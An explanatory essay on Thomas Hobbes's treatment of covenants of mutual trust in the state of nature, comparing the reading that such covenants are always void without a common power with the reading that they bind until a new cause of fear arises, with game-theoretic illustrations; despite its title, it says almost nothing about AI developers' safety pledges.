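# Hobbes on when covenants of mutual trust are void, and what this implies for AI developers' safety pledges

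## What Hobbes means by a covenant and by the state of nature

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that an agreement in which neither side has yet done its part becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion" if no authority can make the parties keep it. Once one side has done its part, the other must do the same, and where such an authority exists, both must. The doctrine bears on AI developers because they make public safety promises while competing with one another, and each may doubt that its rivals will keep theirs.

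Hobbes had already worked out versions of the doctrine in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640) and *De Cive* (1642). In all three books it is one step in a longer argument for obeying the government one has. Hoekstra (2007) says in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind* that Hobbes wrote less to persuade people without a government to set one up than to frighten those who had one into keeping it. He sought to frighten them with the prospect of life in the state of nature.

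### The state of nature

The state of nature is the condition of people, or of bodies such as kingdoms, with no common power over them. A common power is an authority over both parties with the right and the force to compel them to keep their covenants. Hobbes describes the state of nature in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, starting from the claim that people are roughly equal. They differ in strength, but the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others, and they differ less in practical judgement than they think. Because of this equality, no stable ranking can form, and anyone may hope to get what anyone else has. When two people want a thing they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies.

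Hobbes names three main causes of quarrel. Men fight for gain (competition), for safety (diffidence, meaning distrust) and for reputation (glory), the last over trifles such as a smile or a difference of opinion. Of the three, distrust matters most for agreements. A farmer who would gladly stay inside his own fence knows that some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and that if he waits they may arrive in numbers and take his crop, his liberty or his life. His best protection is to strike first and master as many others as he can. Hobbes calls this anticipation, and thinks we should allow it because the farmer needs it to survive. The farmer's neighbours reason the same way about him. Hoekstra points out that Hobbes's conclusion does not require everyone to share one motive, since a few people who seek gain or glory are enough to give the timid more reason to attack early.

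Hobbes calls this condition war, by which he means a known readiness to fight that lasts as long as "there is no assurance to the contrary". He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Two parties can therefore be at war in his sense for years without fighting.

Hobbes conceded that the state of nature had never existed over the whole world at once, but he gave three examples of it. The first was the peoples of America, whom he described, drawing heavily on European travel writing, as having no government beyond small families. The second was any country that had fallen into civil war. The third was the relation between sovereigns, who face one another in "the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Hoekstra takes this relation to be a real instance of the state of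 nature, not just an illustration of it. If he is right, the state of nature can exist alongside government, because a kingdom with law inside its borders has none between itself and the next kingdom.

Hobbes's comparison of kings to gladiators also implies that an organized body can be in the state of nature toward its rivals and still prosper. His list of what people lack in that state (industry, farming, navigation, arts, letters) describes individuals who have no government at all. Kings, he says, keep up their subjects' industry by their warlike posture, so the same misery does not follow.

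Hobbes also says something in chapter 13 that causes problems later: where there is no common power there is no law, and where there is no law nothing can be unjust. No one owns anything either, and people only hold things for as long as they can keep them.

### The right of nature and the second law

In the state of nature, people do have the right of nature, which is each person's liberty to use his own power as he himself judges best for preserving his life. "Right" here means only the absence of obligation, so one person's right puts nobody else under a duty. Since almost anything might help against an enemy, and each person judges for himself what helps, the right extends to everything, "even to one another's body". As long as everyone keeps this right, nobody can count on living out a normal lifespan.

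Reason therefore suggests certain rules for staying alive, which Hobbes calls laws of nature. The first is that everyone ought to seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it, and may use every advantage of war where he has no such hope. From this Hobbes derives the second law. A person should be willing, "when others are so too", to lay down his right to all things, so far as he thinks peace and his own defence require it, and should be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. The condition that others be willing too is part of the law. Someone who gave up his right while the rest kept theirs would "expose himself to prey", which Hobbes says no one has a duty to do.

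To lay down a right is to give up the liberty of hindering someone else. The other person gains no new right, since he already had a right to everything, but he faces one less obstacle. In the example from *De Cive*, a man who sells a farm gives up only his own right to it, and third parties keep whatever rights they had. One can renounce a right without caring who benefits, or transfer it to a particular person. Hobbes holds that a transfer requires that person's acceptance, and if he refuses, the original holder keeps the right.

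Someone who has laid down a right is from then on "obliged, or bound" not to take it back. Hobbes calls taking it back injustice or injury, because the person acts without right, having given the right away. People bind themselves by signs, usually words and actions together. Hobbes says such bonds hold only through fear of some bad consequence of breaking them, "for nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". People cannot give away certain rights whatever they say, above all the right to resist an attacker who comes to kill. Hobbes thinks people part with rights only for some good to themselves, and nobody could expect any good from parting with that one.

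### Contract, covenant and the three timings

Hobbes defines contracts and covenants in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*. A contract is a mutual transfer of rights. One party may transfer the right to a thing now and deliver the thing later, in which case the other party must trust them to deliver it. A contract in which at least one party is trusted to perform later is a covenant, and Hobbes calls the later performance keeping faith.

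Suppose one household has grain to spare and another has timber. They might swap the two on the spot. Or the first household might hand over its grain at harvest and wait until spring for the timber. Or they might agree in June that the grain will come in September and the timber the following spring. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes argues that these are the only possible kinds of contract, because neither party trusts the other, or only one does, or both do. The third arrangement, in which both trust, is a covenant of mutual trust, a contract that neither party has yet performed.

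The verdicts in the table are those Hobbes gives in chapter 14.

| Timing | Grain and timber | In the state of nature | Under a common power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both deliver now | They swap on the spot | Complete at once; nobody has to trust anybody | The same |
| One delivers now | Grain today, timber in spring | Binds the household that owes timber | Binds the household that owes timber |
| Neither delivers now | Grain in September, timber in spring | Void upon any reasonable suspicion | Binds both; the household due to deliver first must do so |

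Barter makes the timings easy to see, but the most important covenants in a state of nature would be promises of restraint. Course notes on *Leviathan* from Pomona College give the example of a pact in which I promise not to sneak up on you at night so long as you do not threaten me. Such a pact is the obvious remedy for distrust, but neither side ever finishes performing it, because each must rely on the other every night. According to the notes, people who did not trust one another before they made the pact have little reason to trust one another to keep it.

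### Free gifts and bare promises

When only one side transfers a right, Hobbes calls the transfer a free gift rather than a contract. The giver may hope for friendship, service, a reputation for charity or greatness of mind, relief from the pain of pity, or a reward in heaven, but he has not bargained for it. The recipient owes gratitude under the fourth law of nature, and if he shows none he is guilty of ingratitude, not injustice.

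A bare promise does not even amount to a gift. It consists of words about the future, given for nothing in return, and by itself it obliges no one. Hobbes argues largely from verb tense. If I say "tomorrow I will give", I show that I have not given yet, so the right stays mine until I do something further to transfer it. If I say "I give this to you, to be delivered tomorrow", I have transferred tomorrow's right today. In *De Cive* he also argues from fairness. People who are easily moved to do good should not be bound by every passing expression of kindness; the promiser must have time to think again, as the other person may come to deserve the gift less. Hobbes says that a man who promises often and seldom gives deserves blame for levity, and should be called a "Doson", Greek for someone who is always about to give, rather than a donor.

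Other signs can make up for the weakness of the words. Hobbes's example is a prize for the winner of a race. The prize is a free gift and the offer refers to the future, yet the winner can claim the prize as his due. If the man who offered it had not wanted people to take him at his word, "he should not have let them run". By letting them run in reliance on his offer, he showed that he meant it.

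In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes gives a psychological explanation of why the same words about the future bind in a covenant but not in a promised gift. A man who promises a gift is still deliberating and has not yet willed anything, whereas a man who makes a covenant has finished deliberating and so has lost the liberty not to perform. Eggers (2009), in *Liberty and contractual obligation in Hobbes*, objects that a person can change his mind after either kind of promise, so if one counts as an act of will, the other must too. He concludes that, for Hobbes, covenants oblige because breaking them would cause harm, including the failure of the whole attempt to get out of war.

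The objection seems right about the early argument. In *Leviathan* Hobbes puts more weight on what the promiser let the other party believe. If a man has already received the benefit he made his promise for, he must have been content for the other party to rely on him, or the other would not have performed first. This is a better argument, but it gives much less support to a covenant that neither side has performed than to one that one side has.

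### How far the laws of nature bind

Hobbes's third law of nature is that people perform the covenants they have made, but he holds that the laws of nature do not always require action. They always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, which means that everyone must sincerely want them to take effect, but they bind *in foro externo*, in outward action, only where it is safe to act on them. A man who was modest and tractable and kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others", and the laws of nature, which are rules for preserving life, cannot require that. However, someone who is sufficiently assured that others will observe the laws but does not observe them himself is seeking war.

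So the laws of nature still apply in the state of nature, but what they require changes. Hoekstra stresses that they still demand an "unfeigned and constant endeavour" toward peace, and that hurting someone there for no purpose of self-preservation is wrong, even if Hobbes would not usually call it unjust. The duty is also inward. Hobbes says that a person can break a law of nature even by an act that conforms to it, if he believes he is acting against it. A party that makes a covenant hoping for an excuse to drop it therefore seems to do wrong whether or not the excuse arrives.

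### The puzzle

Hobbes's statements about covenants of mutual trust are in tension. In chapter 14, he says that any reasonable suspicion voids such a covenant in the state of nature, since whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. Two paragraphs later, he restricts this rule to fears whose cause arises after the parties have made the covenant, such as a new act showing that the other party does not intend to perform. Together, these passages suggest that the covenant is valid until such a cause arises.

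In chapter 15 he seems to rule that out. He repeats that covenants of mutual trust are invalid where either side fears non-performance, and adds that nobody can remove the cause of that fear while men remain in their natural condition. He then writes that "the validity of covenants begins not but with the constitution of a civil power". In the next paragraphs he answers the Fool, a character who sees no reason to keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him, and says of mutual promises without security that "such promises are no covenants". Yet in chapter 14 he had said that a prisoner of war freed on a promise of ransom must pay it, even though there is no civil power over both captor and captive.

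*Justice and obligation* (2013), a Pomona College seminar handout, identifies three conflicting claims and supports each with quotations from Hobbes: there is no injustice in the state of nature, injustice is the breach of a valid covenant, and there are valid covenants in the state of nature. Anyone who broke one of those covenants would commit an injustice, which is impossible under the first claim.

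Haste in writing a single book cannot explain this, because Hobbes had done the same earlier in *De Cive*. There he wrote that "a just suspicion" invalidates such covenants in the state of nature, and that the doubting party must judge for himself whether the other is likely to perform. He then added a note denying that a fear is just unless some new cause for it has appeared.

Whether a covenant of mutual trust can bind in the state of nature depends on whether the lack of a common power is enough by itself to make suspicion reasonable. If it is, every such covenant is void from the start, and it is hard to see why Hobbes required a new cause for suspicion. If it is not, such a covenant can bind before any civil power exists, which he denies in chapter 15.

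## The reading on which no covenant of mutual trust binds without a common power

On the always-void reading, the lack of a common power by itself makes suspicion reasonable. Two parties who exchange promises in the state of nature owe each other nothing until one of them has acted. Several of Hobbes's bluntest sentences support this reading, as does his main argument in chapter 14, which starts from the weakness of promises and ends with a right that nobody can give up.

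### Why the first performer has no assurance

Suppose the two households agreed in June to exchange grain in September for timber in the spring. When September comes, the household with the grain has only its neighbour's promise to rely on. Hobbes holds that words are "too weak to bridle" passions such as ambition, greed and anger unless people fear some power that can force them to perform.

He defends this claim later in the chapter, in his discussion of oaths. Only two things could strengthen a person's word: fear of the consequences of breaking it, or pride in appearing not to need to break it. Hobbes thinks such pride is too rare to count on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or sensual pleasure, who are most of mankind. That leaves fear, either of God or of the people one would wrong. People commonly fear one another more than they fear God, but before there is a government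 even this fear does little to make them keep their promises, because nobody knows who is stronger until they fight. A household that keeps back its timber can always hope to win the fight that follows. The two households could swear an oath by the God each of them fears, and Hobbes says they can do nothing more. He adds that the oath does not increase the obligation, since a covenant binds without an oath if it is lawful and does not bind at all if it is unlawful.

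In the state of nature, each person decides whether their own fear is reasonable, since people are "judges of the justness of their own fears". Hobbes had argued for this in *The Elements of Law*. If it were against reason for me to judge my own danger, someone else would have to judge it. But if he may judge my affairs, I may equally judge his, including his judgment of my danger, so the decision comes back to me. No third party can therefore rule that the grain household's fear is unfounded. The timber household may protest, but its opinion has no more authority than its neighbour's.

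A judge can find that a party's fear was unreasonable and hold him to his agreement. Without a judge, "any reasonable suspicion" comes close to meaning any suspicion the party sincerely has. Nobody has the authority to overrule him, but he can still judge badly, so his right to private judgement doesn't show that he always has good grounds for doubt. To show that, the always-void reading depends on Hobbes's claim about the passions.

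So far the argument shows only that performing first is unwise, but Hobbes also explains why the covenant is invalid. Whoever performs first without assurance would "betray himself to his enemy", which conflicts with his inalienable right to protect his own life and livelihood. Hobbes means "enemy" literally, since the state of nature is a state of war. He holds that if a person's words seem to give up the right of self-defence, he cannot have understood how others would take them. This is why a promise not to resist force is always void. On the always-void reading, a promise to perform first fails for a similar reason, since nobody could mean to agree to put himself in an enemy's power.

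The argument works best for promises of restraint, where a mistake can be fatal. It also works fairly well for the grain, because a household that gives up part of its harvest and gets no timber has less to live on, while its neighbour has more. It is hard to see how the argument applies to a trifle, such as a basket of apples promised in return for a song. Hobbes draws no line between large and small stakes, so a defender of the reading has to say that even small losses matter in a war of all against all.

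Hobbes then considers the same two parties under a government. There "that fear is no more reasonable", so the party due to perform first must do so. His wording implies that the fear was reasonable before. The parties have the same passions and have exchanged the same words as in the state of nature, and only the power over them is new. This is the best evidence in the passage that the suspicion was reasonable because there was no such power.

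### Chapters 15 and 17

In chapter 15, Hobbes says that nobody can remove the cause of such fear before there is a government. He seems to mean the natural condition itself rather than particular signs of bad faith, since many neighbours give no such signs and those who do can sometimes explain them.

Hobbes says the power that would remove it must compel people "equally" and threaten a punishment greater than the benefit they expect from breaking their covenant. A power that could punish only one of the parties would not meet this description.

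Hobbes claims that covenants become valid only under a civil power. He supports this with a definition of justice from the Schools, the medieval university tradition, as the constant will to give every man his own. He argues that without a coercive power nobody has anything of his own, so nothing is unjust, not even breaking a covenant. But this argument proves more than the always-void reading needs, since it would also void covenants that one side has already performed, such as a freed prisoner's promise of ransom. To keep Hobbes consistent, a defender of the reading must take his sentence about validity to cover only covenants of mutual trust, which are the subject at the start of his paragraph.

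The best-known line on the subject comes from chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, which opens the Second Part. Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", with no strength to secure anyone. He adds that without a power great enough to keep people safe, everyone will, and lawfully may, rely on his own strength against everyone else. This permission supports the always-void reading. The famous line supports it less than it seems to, because it is about security, and a promise could oblige someone and still fail to protect the person who relied on it.

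### The versions of 1640 and 1668

Hobbes put the doctrine most flatly in his earliest version, in *The Elements of Law*. There he considers covenants in which neither party performs at once and nobody can compel either of them. He argues that because people are so ready to take advantage of everything for their own benefit, whoever performs first only betrays himself to the other's covetousness or some other passion. He concludes that such covenants are "of none effect". In this sentence he does not make the result depend on anyone having become suspicious.

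His next reason is more conditional. Nobody has reason to perform first "if the other be likely not to perform afterward", and while the parties remain in the state of nature, the one who doubts "shall be judge himself" of whether that is likely. This leaves room for a party who judges that the other probably will perform. But Hobbes does not require in this paragraph that the doubt come from something new, though he does in both *De Cive* and *Leviathan*. A defender of the always-void reading can say that the 1640 text gives the original doctrine and the later requirement only qualifies it, while an opponent can say that Hobbes changed his mind.

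In the paragraph from 1640, Hobbes also says that a common power both compels the second performer and takes away the parties' "private judgments in this point". If it only compelled performance, someone could still claim to be afraid and refuse to go first. Under a government, his own judgment about whether his fear excuses him is no longer final.

Hobbes published a Latin revision of *Leviathan* in 1668, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*. In English translation, the Latin sentence makes the covenant invalid upon "any suspicion" about performance and has no equivalent of "reasonable". It also contrasts a first performer in a commonwealth, who is certain that the other party will perform, with one who is uncertain. Both changes fit the always-void reading. If uncertainty alone voids a covenant, no covenant of mutual trust could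 survive in the state of nature, because nobody there is ever certain.

The change may have been deliberate, since Hobbes altered the book for its Latin edition. For example, he cut the closing "Review, and Conclusion", which the political theorist Brito Vieira notes royalist critics had read as a betrayal of Charles I. But he may also have thought the adjective added nothing, given that each party judges its own fears. In the same translation, the suspicion has to "intervene", which suggests that the covenant is valid until a suspicion arises. The Latin therefore favours the always-void reading only slightly.

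### How sure the first performer has to be

Some simple arithmetic makes the first performer's problem more exact. Suppose the grain household gains *b* if both sides perform and loses *l* if it delivers its grain and gets no timber. If it keeps its grain, it neither gains nor loses. Let *p* be the chance that the other household performs after receiving the grain. The expected value of performing first is then *pb* − (1 − *p*)*l*, which is greater than zero only if

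*p* > *l* / (*b* + *l*).

These figures are illustrative, and Hobbes did no such calculation. With *b* = 1 and *l* = 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the household thinks its neighbour is 70 per cent likely to deliver, performing first has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, and it should keep its grain. At 90 per cent, the value is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the exchange is worth the risk. So a household can be right to refuse even when it thinks its neighbour will probably deliver.

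The threshold depends on the ratio between the loss and the gain. If the loss were 99 instead of 4, the household would need to be more than 99 per cent sure. If the gain and the loss were both 4, anything above 50 per cent would be enough. This is a problem for the always-void reading. Hobbes describes the state of nature as so miserable that escaping it would be worth a great deal, and the more an agreement is worth, the less assurance anyone needs before risking it.

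A defender can reply that the danger of the state of nature makes *l* large too, because a party that trusts the wrong person may die. The formula also shows only when it is prudent to perform first. Someone who thinks peace is worth the risk is free to deliver his grain, and doing so obliges his neighbour to deliver the timber, but it does not follow that he had a duty to take that risk. On Hobbes's account, he could not have promised away his right to defend his life, however good the odds.

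The arithmetic allows *p* to exceed the threshold for some pairs of people in the state of nature. A man might know his brother well enough to be 95 per cent sure of him. Hobbes says that small families in America lived in concord without any larger government, though he attributes this to "natural lust" rather than covenants. "No covenant of mutual trust binds" follows from "most people should not perform first" only if nobody in the state of nature can ever have enough assurance. This assumption is probably the reading's weakest point, since Hobbes's account of the passions describes most people, not all.

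### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

How likely the second performer is to deliver depends on what he wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two models. Hoekstra notes that readers have often treated the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. In the Pomona College notes' version of the story behind the name, a prosecutor offers two prisoners a deal. If only one gives evidence, he goes free and the other serves eight years. If both give evidence, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves two. Each prisoner serves less time by giving evidence, whatever the other does. He serves no time instead of two years if the other keeps quiet, and five years instead of eight if the other gives evidence. So both give evidence and serve five years, although they would have served only two if both had kept quiet.

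The notes apply the same structure to the choice between attacking and waiting. Each person does best if he attacks while the other waits, and worst if he waits while the other attacks. A non-aggression pact does not change these incentives.

In an assurance game, by contrast, each party prefers to perform if the other does, and holds back only when it fears the other will not. The table gives one party's results in each game, using the same illustrative gain of 1 and loss of 4.

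| Game | Choice | If the other performs | If the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Perform | 1 | −4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 2 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Perform | 1 | −4 |
| Assurance game | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in what a party gets by accepting the other's performance and giving nothing back. In the prisoner's dilemma this is worth 2, so holding back is better whatever the other does, and no amount of trust gives a party reason to perform. In the assurance game it is worth 0, and a party should perform if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will.

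Hobbes's state of nature contains people with both sets of preferences. Suppose one neighbour in four would take the grain and give no timber, the other three would give the timber, and the grain household cannot tell them apart. Its chance of meeting an honest neighbour is then 0.75, below the 0.8 it needs, so it keeps its grain and the covenant fails even though most of its neighbours are honest. A pact of restraint is harder still, because both sides must act at once. The honest neighbours make the same calculation and also refuse to perform, which further lowers the chance that any given neighbour will.

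If a common power takes 2 from anyone who accepts the other party's performance without performing in return, the payoff of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes 0, and the game becomes the assurance game. Once the timber household has the grain, it does better by delivering the timber than by keeping it. The grain household knows this, so it can safely go first. This is why Hobbes requires a punishment greater than the benefit of the breach.

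### Why repetition does not rescue trust

People who live near each other usually meet more than once, and repeated meetings can make cooperation worthwhile. A party might play tit-for-tat, cooperating at the first meeting and afterwards copying whatever the other did last time. If enough people did this, they would learn to cooperate without a sovereign, which would undermine Hobbes's case for government.

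Hoekstra argues that such habits are unlikely to develop in the condition Hobbes describes. They require first meetings that carry little risk, but in the state of nature a first meeting may be a matter of killing or being killed. Killing or crippling a stranger may also make a person safer, which gives him a reason to attack apart from anything he could take. And the same two people may never meet again, especially if one of them dies. Hoekstra points out that if one party even thinks the other may not expect another meeting, both have reason to treat the encounter as their only one. In the assurance game, a party might cooperate to reassure the other, but he thinks the hope of future benefits is again too uncertain to justify the risk.

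In the threshold formula, if one honest exchange led to ten, each worth 1, *b* would rise to 10, and with a loss of 4 the threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.29. Repetition would then make trust much easier. But if the first mistake could be fatal, and the party put that loss at 1,000, the prospect of ten exchanges would lower the threshold only to about 0.99.

This argument is strong for pacts of restraint but weaker for trade. The households could exchange one sack of grain for one bundle of timber at a time and stop at the first default, so neither would ever risk much. A defender of Hobbes would have to say that meeting to trade is itself dangerous, because a neighbour who comes for one sack learns where the rest is stored.

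Hoekstra argues that Hobbes's description of the state of nature in *De Cive* as the domain of passion does not rule out game theory, because a model can count as rational whatever seems to further a person's aims, even aims that come from passion. But he warns that people who use such models tend to leave out the parts of Hobbes that do not fit. His argument is about whether people would cooperate, so it supports the always-void reading only because Hobbes makes the validity of these covenants depend on the first performer's assurance.

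### How anyone could set up a sovereign

The main objection to the always-void reading is that it seems to make government by agreement impossible. In chapter 17, Hobbes describes the founding of a commonwealth as if every man said to every other that he gives up his right of governing himself to some man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. These people have no common power over them yet, so on this reading their covenant does not bind them, and they can never create the power that would have made it valid.

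One reply, based on Hobbes's view of verb tense, explains how a sovereign could get his title but not how he could get his power. In the founding formula the speaker says "I authorise", not "I will authorise", so he transfers his right immediately. If everyone does this at once, nobody has to trust anyone to transfer a right later, and the agreement is closer to a swap than to a covenant of mutual trust. But a sovereign needs obedience as well as rights. His power consists of people who will come when he calls them, and each of them must still trust the others to come.

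Another reply is that commonwealths need not begin this way. Hobbes also allows for sovereignty by acquisition, in which a conqueror spares the defeated and they promise to obey him in return. The conqueror has already performed, so this is not a covenant of mutual trust, and he has an army to enforce it. This reply is better, and most real governments probably owe more to conquest than to a meeting of equals. Its defenders must still explain what held the conqueror's army together before he won, and accept that Hobbes's other route, commonwealth by institution, is hard to explain on their reading.

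Hoekstra reports that some readers treat the founding covenant as only a thought experiment about what citizens would have agreed to, in which case it would not matter whether anyone could validly make it. But he finds little evidence that Hobbes thought a person could owe anything because of an agreement he would have made in other circumstances. Hoekstra's own account of Hobbes's purpose somewhat weakens the objection. If Hobbes was writing mainly to keep people obedient to an existing government, he had less need to show how people without one could create it.

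Alliances raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. In his answer to the Fool, Hobbes says that nobody in the state of nature can hope to survive without confederates, and confederates promise to defend one another in the future. The Pomona College notes point out that these allies must be keeping their covenants, or a man would lose nothing by being shut out. A defender of the always-void reading can reply that a shared danger holds the allies together without any valid covenant. Chapter 17 partly supports this. Hobbes says there that people who unite against a common enemy fall back into war among themselves once the enemy is gone, because their interests differ.

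## The reading on which a covenant binds until a new cause of fear appears

On the new-cause reading, the grain and timber households are bound from the day they agree in June. Either may go free only if something that happens later shows that the other does not mean to perform. The lack of a common power cannot free them, because both knew about it when they promised.

### The paragraph in *Leviathan* and the note in *De Cive*

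The main evidence is a short paragraph in chapter 14, where Hobbes writes that the cause of fear that invalidates a covenant must always come after the covenant, "as some new fact or other sign of the will not to perform". "Fact" here means a deed. His reason is that whatever could not hinder a man from promising should not count as a hindrance to performing. In June the grain household knew that people are greedy, that nobody could punish its neighbour, and that the timber would come months after the grain. It promised anyway, so it cannot use any of this as an excuse in September.

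*De Cive* makes it hard to confine this paragraph to life under a government, as a defender of the always-void reading might try to do because the preceding paragraph is about the "civil estate". In that book, Hobbes says that covenants of mutual trust are invalid in the state of nature "if there arise a just suspicion". His note on the word "arise" explains that a fear is just only if a new cause for it appears, either something the other party has done or some other token that he will not perform. He adds that a cause too weak to keep a man from making the compact must not "authorize the breach of it". He could hardly call non-performance a breach if the compact had never bound anyone.

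Hobbes also gave the requirement more prominence as he rewrote the doctrine. It was absent in 1640, appeared in a note he added to the second edition of *De Cive* in 1647, and has its own paragraph in the main text of *Leviathan*. This looks more like a considered correction than a slip.

Hobbes uses the same principle in chapter 15, against people who think they need not keep covenants with heretics or habitual promise-breakers. If a man's fault is enough to discharge our covenant with him, he argues, it should have been enough to stop us making it. So a household that makes a covenant with a notorious cheat cannot later use his reputation as a reason to break it, but needs evidence that he intends to cheat this time.

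### Princes, leagues and cities

Hobbes applied the rule to princes, who have no common power over them. He says that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it unless "some new and just cause of fear" arises to renew the war. The prince was afraid when he signed and presumably still is, but that old fear does not release him, however well founded it may be. Hobbes adds "as hath been said before", referring to his earlier rule about new causes.

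A peace is a pact of continuing restraint, in which each prince relies on the other every day, so it can still be a covenant of mutual trust after the stronger prince has stopped fighting. One could object that the weaker prince has by then received his benefit and is a second performer, like the prisoner who owes a ransom, whom Hobbes discusses alongside him. But Hobbes says that a new fear ends the prince's duty to keep the peace, and he gives no similar exception to the prisoner's duty to pay. This difference makes sense if the peace is still a covenant of mutual trust.

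In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines leagues as connections of men by covenants. Where nobody has the power to compel the members, he says, a league is valid only as long as no just cause of distrust arises. He concludes that leagues between commonwealths are "not only lawful, but also profitable for the time they last". (He takes a different view of leagues among subjects, who already have a sovereign to protect them.) If covenants of mutual trust were always void without a power to enforce them, leagues between commonwealths would never be valid, and it is hard to see what Hobbes could mean by "the time they last".

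In a less familiar example from *De Cive*, Hobbes imagines two cities in the state of nature that make a contract on the condition that, if one fails to perform, the other may kill. He says this presupposes another contract between them, not to kill before the appointed day. If the day comes without performance, "the right of Warre returns". For the right to return, it must have been suspended, so each city was obliged not to attack the other during the interval, although neither had finished performing and no one had power over both.

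The new-cause reading also solves the main problem with the always-void reading, discussed in the last section. People founding a commonwealth can make a valid covenant before they have a sovereign. It binds them unless one of them gives the others a new reason for fear, and once the sovereign has enough power to compel them, such fears no longer excuse anyone. Until the sovereign first uses force effectively, a defection could still undo the agreement, though this period may be short.

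### Void from the start and void from a certain day

Lawyers distinguish a void contract, which never had any effect, from a voidable one, which has effect until a party entitled to cancel it does so. A contract to commit murder is void, while one obtained by fraud is usually voidable, so it stands if the victim decides to keep it. Covenants of mutual trust in the state of nature are void on the always-void reading and closer to voidable on the new-cause reading. The match with voidable contracts is imperfect because Hobbes says that the suspicion makes the covenant void and does not mention a party having to cancel it.

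The two readings differ on what the households may do during the summer. Suppose a third household offers salt for the same grain in July. If the June covenant is void, the grain household may accept without wronging anyone, but if the covenant is valid until a new cause of fear appears, accepting is an injustice. The July promise would then also be "null", because Hobbes holds that a man who has transferred his right to one person today cannot transfer it to another tomorrow.

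Hobbes's wording in chapter 14 fits this distinction. He calls a covenant not to defend oneself against force "always void", and says that a promise of something known to be impossible "is no covenant". He uses neither phrase in that chapter for covenants of mutual trust, which become void "upon" a suspicion. He also distinguishes defects present at the start from problems that arise later. If something proves impossible only after the parties have agreed to it, the covenant still binds the promiser to its value, or else to an honest attempt.

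But a passage in the same chapter counts against the new-cause reading. Hobbes says that men are freed of their covenants in two ways, by performing and by being forgiven. If a covenant of mutual trust binds in June and a suspicion ends it in August, then suspicion is a third way of being freed, and Hobbes doesn't list it. An always-void reader can easily explain the omission, since nobody needs to be freed from a covenant that never bound them.

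The best reply is that such a covenant is conditional from the beginning. Each household promises to perform unless the other shows that it will not. If the condition fails, the household has nothing left to perform, so it does not need to be released. The case of the weaker prince supports this reply, because Hobbes says both that the prince is bound and that a new fear can end his duty. The list of two therefore cannot exclude that case.

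### Whether a promise proves trust

Hobbes's reason for requiring a new cause seems to assume that anyone who promises must have been willing to run the risks he knew about. But the timber household risks nothing by promising, because it will not cut any logs until the grain has arrived. It might think its neighbour a liar and promise anyway to see what happens, so its promise does not show that it trusts its neighbour.

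This is true of the timber household, but it never needs the excuse, because by the time its turn comes it already has the grain and need not fear that the other side won't perform. Only the household that must go first has a use for the plea of suspicion, and its promise exposed it to risk if it meant to keep it. In a pact of restraint, such as the weaker prince's peace, both parties run the risk from the first night.

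A first performer might still promise insincerely, planning to use the wickedness of mankind as his excuse when September comes. But Hobbes says that the old fear "ought not to be admitted" as a hindrance, and this rule about excuses applies whatever the promiser privately felt. Someone who lets his neighbour plan around his word has given up the right to use what he already knew as an excuse, just as a man who offers a prize and lets people run for it must pay the winner.

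For a household that did promise in good faith, the rule also follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. On the last section's illustrative figures, going first is prudent only at more than 80 per cent confidence. In June the grain household thinks its neighbour is 90 per cent likely to deliver, or odds of 9 to 1. That estimate already allows for human greed and the absence of courts, so the household has no reason to change it if nothing happens. Then in August it learns that its neighbour has been offering the timber to someone else. If a cheat is three times as likely to do this as an honest trader, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, and going first is no longer prudent. If a cheat is only twice as likely, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent, and the household should still deliver.

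The calculation doesn't help a household that was only 60 per cent confident in June. It made a bad bargain, and under Hobbes's rule it must keep it. An always-void reader will object that nobody can be bound to such a bet when his life depends on it, because no one can give up the right to defend himself. The best answer is again the weaker prince, who Hobbes says must keep his treaty even though it leaves him exposed to a stronger enemy. The prince cannot give up the right to resist when the enemy attacks him, but a promise to keep the peace does not require him to do so.

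### The doubter as judge, and what "reasonable" requires

In the article of *De Cive* to which the note belongs, Hobbes lets the doubting party judge whether the other is likely to perform. That seems to make the requirement of a new cause ineffective. If the grain household decides for itself whether its neighbour will deliver, it presumably also decides whether anything new has happened, and it can always find something.

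But a judge with no court above him can still misapply the law. Hobbes put the right to judge in the article and the requirement of a new cause in a note to it, and the two are consistent if the note states the question the judge has to answer. On that reading, the household must ask whether its neighbour has done something since June that shows an intention to default, rather than merely whether it feels afraid.

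In a note elsewhere in the chapter, Hobbes explains how private judgement can go wrong. By "right reason" in the state of nature he means each man's own reasoning, but only when it proceeds from true principles correctly put together. He says that every breach of the laws of nature consists in false reasoning, or in the folly of people who fail to see what they must do for others in order to preserve themselves. A man can therefore reason sincerely and still break these laws. But Hobbes also says that without a government no man can tell right reason from false except by comparing it with his own, so nobody has the authority to apply the standard to anyone else.

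Suppose the grain household dreams that its neighbour will cheat, wakes up terrified, and keeps its grain. The fear is sincere but groundless. The neighbour has done nothing and given no sign that he intends to cheat, so on the new-cause reading the covenant still binds, and the household breaks it by keeping the grain. That breach is a new deed, which gives the neighbour good reason to doubt the household's word.

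Hobbes's test also excludes some well-grounded fears. A household may have excellent evidence that most of its neighbours cheat, but if it already had that evidence in June, its fear is not "just" in the note's sense. A "reasonable" fear therefore seems to require new evidence about this party's will.

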